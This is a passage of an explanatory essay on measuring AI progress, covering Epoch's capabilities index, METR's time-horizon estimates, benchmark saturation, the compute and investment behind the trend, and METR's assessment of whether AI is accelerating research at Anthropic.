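On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, o1 reached 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. ProPakistani reported a new record of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, have since taken the top two places. They also lead a separate index, according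 to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Small differences in ECI scores mean little. Scores can shift when Epoch AI refits the index with new data, and another Epoch page lists GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch gave a range of about 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 in late 2025. But the 40-point rise since GPT-4 is far larger than any of these variations.

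A more serious problem is that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the index overestimate some models, and it tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

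### Measuring AI in human working time

Hours are easier to picture than ECI points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures them. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length:

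P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

METR's estimates have risen enormously:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
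| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Poleg's *Old/New* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 188 days over the whole period, and faster in recent years. The figures for individual models are less precise than they look. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised the estimate to 3.6 hours in January 2026 after enlarging its set of tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth.

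The time horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. METR compares its human testers to new hires, because they lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

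In May 2026, on the day it added Mythos Preview, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, that length is beyond most of the tasks, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours.

When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra amount to about 3.2 doublings, which would take the horizon from 3.6 hours to about 33 hours. METR's current tasks are too short to check this.

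### How quickly tests run out

Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch soon declared the test saturated. Between those two results, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, but removing faulty ones could explain only a small part of the rise.

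A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored less than 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the higher figure.

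The like-for-like increase, from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, is still remarkable. The other 37 points came from changing the harness around the same model. Customers who use the better harness benefit from that gain, but a chart that showed it as half a year of improvement in the model would be wrong.

Researchers can still find harder tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents complete some projects that would take people weeks. METR found that agents do best on work that is easy to check and much worse on work that requires strategic judgment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports an even larger piece of checkable work, in which the models took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer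 can verify.

### Laws and trends

These results show that AI has improved rapidly on many kinds of task. Projecting that improvement into the future requires another assumption, which the philosopher Karl Popper examined in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper distinguished laws, which apply wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which are facts about a particular period. It is a law that water at sea level boils at about 100°C. If the water in a kettle has been getting hotter for two minutes, that is a trend, and it will end if someone turns off the stove.

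Popper thought that people who predict the course of history often mistake trends for laws. They may know that a trend depends on certain conditions, but they fail to imagine those conditions changing. He pointed out that a trend such as population growth could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

AI researchers have something closer to a law in scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more computing power and data. But these laws predict only what will happen if somebody uses more computing power, not whether anyone will pay for the chips.

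In 1965 Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the prediction to a doubling every two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, then held for decades, partly because the industry organised itself to sustain it. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps that set out how small components needed to be by a given year and which technical problems remained unsolved. A company that made lenses or chemicals could invest in the next generation of chips because it expected the rest of the industry to be ready at the same time.

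Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also let chips run at ever higher speeds. Clock speeds then levelled off because the chips began to overheat, even though the number of transistors kept rising.

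A determinist might reply that an industry with so much to gain was always going to organise itself. That is plausible, but Moore's law then becomes an example of the argument from competition, because companies continued only as long as each expected the others to. If customers had stopped paying for faster chips in 1990, progress would have slowed.

### What the AI trend depends on

AI progress depends most clearly on money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Their boards decide how much to spend, but shareholders and lenders can make them reconsider. If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, so growth will almost certainly have to slow, even if spending never falls.

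Much of that money buys chips. Fortune reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA had earned $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. NVIDIA designs the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs for the most advanced ones. All three respond to customers, but the American government decides whether NVIDIA may sell its best chips to China.

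Data centres also need electricity. In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power companies have to supply this electricity, and regulators and local governments can refuse permission for new plants, power lines or data centres.

Developers then choose how to use the computing power, and much of it goes to serving customers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that OpenAI uses only about a tenth of its research and development computing power for training and the rest for experiments. Researchers use the experiments to find better algorithms, which let them build an equally capable model with less computing power. The paper estimates that algorithms have improved by about 3.5 times a year,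 with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37 times. Researchers choose which ideas to pursue, and their employers decide whether to publish the results.

The last input is data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Publishers and courts help decide which text developers can use. Developers can also have models practise on tasks with checkable answers and reward the successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. This is easier in mathematics and programming than in most other fields, which may be one reason AI has improved so much at both.

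No single person controls all these inputs, and they can partly substitute for each other, since better algorithms make up for scarce chips. The trend is therefore robust to a setback in one input, but less so to a setback that affects them all at once. Chipmakers, power companies and research laboratories all expand because investors expect AI companies to earn far more in the future. If investors stopped believing that, growth in most of these inputs would slow at the same time.

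### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what would happen to METR's time horizon in that case. They assume that the horizon depends on effective computing power, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The quality of the algorithms improves with the amount of computing power that researchers use for experiments. If all computing power for research and development grows at a rate *g*, then after a short adjustment

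growth of horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × *g*

The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The other term, *r*, is the extra benefit from the algorithms that researchers discover by running more experiments. Both *e* and *r* are constant over time in the model, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

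The paper's estimates of about 0.454 for *e* and 0.95 for *r* give an exponent of about 0.89. If computing power grows fourfold each year, the horizon should then grow by 4^0.89, or about 3.4 times, and double roughly every seven months, which is close to the historical trend. If computing power only doubles each year, the horizon should double about every 14 months.

A test of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models. Within each family, the algorithms were nearly the same but the training compute varied. The relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, as the model predicted. But the line flattened slightly for the largest language models, and two families are not much evidence.

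They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives after 32 months instead of 28, but one eight doublings away takes 88 months instead of 56. The slight flattening among the largest models would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

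The most important assumption is that computing power limits algorithmic research. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers might change more, because their number could grow much faster than a company's staff. TheZvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR recently estimated AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If that speed-up keeps growing, the paper probably overestimates the delays.

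*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, points out that time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing power grew only three- or fourfold. Recent progress may therefore depend less on total computing power than Whitfill and colleagues assume. But the post also suggests that this gap was probably temporary. Developers had been using very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part quickly. If reinforcement learning used 1% of training compute, multiplying it by 50 would raise the total by only about half. Multiplying it by 50 again would make that total about 17 times larger, which nobody could afford soon.

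The author therefore expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. None is visible in the ECI so far, which rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the same pace as before. The author also expected continued growth in computing power to cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this growth would slow because larger data centres take longer to build. These writers expect each step of progress to take longer when growth in computing power slows, but none expects progress to stop.

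### Capability, use and effect

The measures so far describe what models can do in tests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three things that people often confuse. AI methods are general techniques and models, such as large language models. Applications are the products developers build with them. Adoption is people and organisations using those products and changing how they work. Each can advance at a different speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow because institutions change slowly. Electric motors, for example, took decades to raise productivity much because factories had to rearrange their buildings and work around them.

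A model can score well on benchmarks and still not do the work of a useful employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Adoption by firms is growing, but much more slowly than time horizons. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census question. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on their profits stayed at 37%. Individuals may be changing their habits more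 quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

One would expect AI to have its biggest effect on software, since models are so good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

Part of the gap could arise because writing code is only part of producing software. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If coding accounts for 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can release about 30% more. The flat downloads suggest that users' time and attention may have been the tighter limit.

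Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most offices. It applies less well to AI companies, which can use a model before releasing it and have a strong incentive to do so. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". A forecaster who looked only at the average firm could underestimate how quickly AI affects AI research.

The ECI also does not account for falling prices. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was less than three months old at the time. A company that could not afford the older model might start using the newer one.

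### What an extrapolation can establish

If the highest ECI score keeps rising by about 15 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 166, it will reach about 196 in September 2028. The forecast is reasonable, and someone planning a business or a safety programme would be unwise to ignore it. It depends on investors continuing to pay for more computing power, on that power continuing to improve models at the same rate, and on researchers finding tests hard enough to measure the results.

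Nobody knows whether a model with an ECI score of 196 would be advanced AI. There is no agreed score at which a model matches skilled people at most cognitive work, and the models with the highest scores today still fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

The forecast is also only conditional. Like the ECI chart in Smith's essay, it can't show that investors, companies and governments must keep supplying the money, chips and electricity that sustain the trend.

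## Whether AI progress is speeding up

In September 2026, Naam reviewed the published figures and saw no speed-up in AI progress. Two months later, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because they used different data, scales and comparison periods, and each of these choices can make progress appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration.

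### How the scale changes the answer

A measure that doubles every year accelerates in units but is steady in doublings, like the task lengths in the first section. On a third scale, the same readings slow down:

| Scale | Readings | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Doublings | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Square root of doublings | 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73 | 1, 0.41, 0.32 |

Few people would choose the square root of the number of doublings as a scale, but it isn't wrong, because it puts the four readings in the same order as the other scales do.

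In general, let C(t) be capability, and let φ be any smooth rule that relabels the axis without changing the order. The slope on the new scale is φ′(C) × C′, and that slope changes at the rate

φ′(C) × C″ + φ″(C) × (C′)²

The φ″ term comes entirely from the relabelling and can be large enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown. An analyst could even label each level of capability with the date AI reached it, and any history in which capability keeps rising would then be a straight line.

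A sudden change in the pace of progress is harder to remove by changing the scale used to measure capability. Suppose the pace doubles overnight. Rescaling capability from C to φ(C) multiplies the slope by φ′(C), which is the same just before and just after the change because capability has barely moved. This factor cancels when we divide the new slope by the old one, so the ratio is two on every smooth scale. In practice, though, new models arrive weeks or months apart and their scores are noisy, so it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual bend.

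Anyone who claims an acceleration therefore needs to name a scale, a baseline period and a test. A simple test fits two straight lines that meet at a date T:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − T)

The line's slope is *b* before date T and *b* + *d* afterwards, so progress has sped up if *d* is clearly above zero. The test is too easy to pass if the analyst picks T after looking at the scores, because noisy data usually contain some date after which the line gets steeper by chance.

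Equal spacing is easier to justify for ECI points than for most units. Under Epoch's formula, a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 2.9, whether the model starts at 130 or 160. But five points may not be equally useful to a user at both levels.

### What released models show

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one must have been about 8. A later Epoch page, with data up to the start of September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

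By this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has held roughly the same pace since, so people will find an acceleration if they compare 2025 with 2023 but not if they compare 2026 with 2025.

Start dates matter just as much for METR's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated how quickly the horizon had been doubling since three different dates:

| Starting from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
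|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

All three periods end at the same time, so a later start leaves out older models. The doubling time gets shorter with each later start, as one would expect if progress had accelerated. But the shorter periods also contain fewer models, so one unusually good release has more influence. *METR Time Horizons* gives a lower figure from the same update, with growth of about ten times a year now and about three times a year before 2024, which correspond to doublings every 110 and 230 days.

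A rough calculation from individual models also shows a speed-up, starting around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by a steady pace. The horizon doubled about four times in the 23 months between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour), or about once every five and a half months. It then doubled about every three months up to GPT-5, and about every three and a half months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

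The last of those figures is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Understanding AI concluded at the time that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artefact. METR's tasks have since become too easy for the best models, so the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up later in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

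To study whether AI progress is speeding up, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

TheZvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and the amount of code employees had produced. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few requests it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

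The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a simpler version, that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

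The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, which affects how far apart two models are on the scale. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

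The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them would hide some of its real progress.

METR's overall conclusion relies on more than the AECI. Most of the staff who worked on the project came to believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that somebody can check. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, which would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 16 months or three years, respectively.

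METR explained how it could be wrong in either direction. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the assessment, includes its reasons:

- METR may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because Anthropic may automate more of its research, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.
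- METR may have overestimated it because other things besides AI were also helping Anthropic's research, because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

An unusually slow earlier period could account for much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration. Suppose its scores used to rise by 14 points a year and now rise by 26.6, which is 1.9 times as fast. If a more normal pace for the earlier period would have been 19 points a year, the current pace is only 1.4 times normal.

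### A jump or a lasting change

A one-off jump can also look like an acceleration. If a company's models usually improve by 14 points a year and one unusually large model adds another six, progress that year looks about 40% faster, but the next year's gain is 14 points again.

Claude Mythos Preview's score in the spring gave reason to ask whether AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, scored only one point above the line, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic's best models were improving.

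In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested several explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, since a single model is weak evidence of a trend, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind its rivals. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and the company couldn't keep making its models larger at that rate.

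Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies only as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to Brinsa, METR's later evidence on these unreleased models makes a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. That evidence still covers only a few months.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have mattered, but Anthropic had been increasing it all along, so that growth was already part of the old trend. To make the trend steeper, compute would have had to grow faster than before.

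### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would now be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, when AI did less of the work. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare against.

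Interviews show how AI could be speeding up research. One researcher recalled that when coding up an idea could take two days, the team left some experiments undone. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. This explanation is believable, but it doesn't show how large any speedup is.

Anthropic employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls that METR reviewed, saying that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

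METR's survey of AI users (2026) suggests that self-reports depend heavily on the question asked. The median participant said they worked three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Using standard economic models, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

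### What Anthropic kept back

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the removals included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. METR could still state those conclusions and point out where they relied on missing evidence. Bot Mutiny says that what METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

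Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable fear if the acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions also mean the public has to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust.

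METR disclosed some reasons to be careful about its independence. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

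Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models are improving quickly. But its earlier public statements had tended to understate the acceleration. In an August document, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. According to KSL, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

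Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

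In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below two. A company that waited for proof wouldn't learn that it had crossed such a threshold until well afterwards.

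### Why released models can look on trend

Suppose Anthropic's pace really has doubled. The ECI record for released models could still look like a straight line, for several reasons.

The ECI record is the highest score from any developer, so a company that is behind can speed up without immediately changing how fast the record rises. Suppose the leader has a score of 160 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival at 150 has just doubled its pace to 30 points a year. The rival needs eight months to catch up, and until then the record keeps rising by 15 points a year.

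Companies also use their models before they release them, and the delay can grow. If L is the delay, the best model that the public can use at time *t* is the best one the company had at *t* − L. The public then sees progress at the rate

public rate = internal rate × (1 − growth of the delay)

If the rate of progress inside companies doubles while the delay before release grows by half a month every month, the public rate stays the same, because 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This can't go on for long, since the delay would grow by six months in a year, but a year is about the length of the period METR studied. If a company never releases its best model, the public doesn't see that progress at all.

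TheZvi argues that this kind of gap explains the disagreement. He says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably think progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

The figures support him less than that suggests. Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is 1.9 because METR added newer unreleased models, so those models account only for the increase from 1.7. They are more useful as evidence that the change has lasted.

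Noise would also make a real acceleration take longer to detect. If a company improving by 15 points a year doubled its pace, it would be less than four points ahead of its old trend after three months. Epoch's range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost seven points wide. Several models would have to score above the old trend before anyone could be confident that progress had sped up.

### When improvement feeds on itself

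Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may not keep increasing. Better AI does more research, which leads to better AI, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Whether the pace keeps increasing depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists who study innovation often describe this with a simple equation. Let A be capability and R be research effort:

growth rate of A = *k* × R^λ × A^(−β)

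Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If AI does the research, so that R rises in step with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up as AI improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, even though the amount of research keeps increasing. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that is 0.87 times as long when λ is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long when λ is 0.8.

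These small differences add up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| λ (with β = 1) | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 months | 23 months | 31 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 40 months | Never |
| 0.8 | 27 months | 81 months | Never |

When λ is 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation gives infinite capability after 31 months. Capability can't actually become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. But the equation still shows that a modest change in λ can make the difference between a gradual slowdown and an intelligence explosion.

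The assumption that R rises in step with A matters as much as the exponents do. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times in four decades, while the research effort needed to keep it doubling rose about 18-fold. In the equation, a constant growth rate requires λ × ln 18 to equal β × ln 2²⁰, which makes λ nearly five times as large as β. With those exponents, chip progress would have exploded if research effort had risen in step with the number of transistors. Research effort rose more slowly because companies had to hire people to do the research.

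If research effort rises more slowly than capability, say as A^σ, growth speeds up only when σ × λ is greater than β. The exponent σ will be small if AI can do only some of the work, or if every experiment has to wait for scarce chips. Whitfill and colleagues in effect assumed that σ stays low, because they assumed that computing power limits algorithmic research. METR found no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

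We can't tell from METR's figure of about two whether λ × σ is above β. Suppose an AI tool doubles research effort once, with λ and β both equal to one. The growth rate doubles at first, but it gradually returns to its earlier level as improvements become harder to find, leaving AI one doubling ahead of its old path. In the first few months, an observer would see the same doubled pace as at the beginning of an explosion. The two cases can be told apart later by whether the pace rises again as models improve.

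### What people still have to do

The gap between Anthropic's staff, who feel 12 times as productive, and the company's doubled pace gives a rough idea of what limits the feedback. Take the 12 at face value, and suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of the research process by that factor while leaving the rest unchanged. The whole process becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12)

times as fast. It comes out at two if *s* is about 55%. The other 45% might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

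If these numbers are right, better assistants would add little further speed. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over the remaining 45%. The percentages come from staff estimates, which are too unreliable to treat as exact.

So a lot depends on whether AI can do research without people. METR reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that this could change soon. If it did, *s* would rise, and so would the limit.

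Some of the dispute over recursive self-improvement is about what the term means. KSL quotes Amodei's definition, "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By that definition, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun. The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI system designing its successor without human involvement, and by that definition METR found no recursive self-improvement at Anthropic.

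TheZvi and Cotra both think a further acceleration is likely enough to worry about now. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. TheZvi was mainly surprised that other people were surprised. He mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Experts who underestimated the present pace may also be underestimating what comes next, but their error doesn't show that λ is larger than β.

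### Naam's case from ordinary work

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of benchmark scores exaggerate both what AI can do today and how quickly it is improving. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks, he says, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, while real work is messier, even in computer science.

Naam supports this with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. He says this length grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. It also fell short of the forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. He adds that the gap between the forecasts and the real data is widening.

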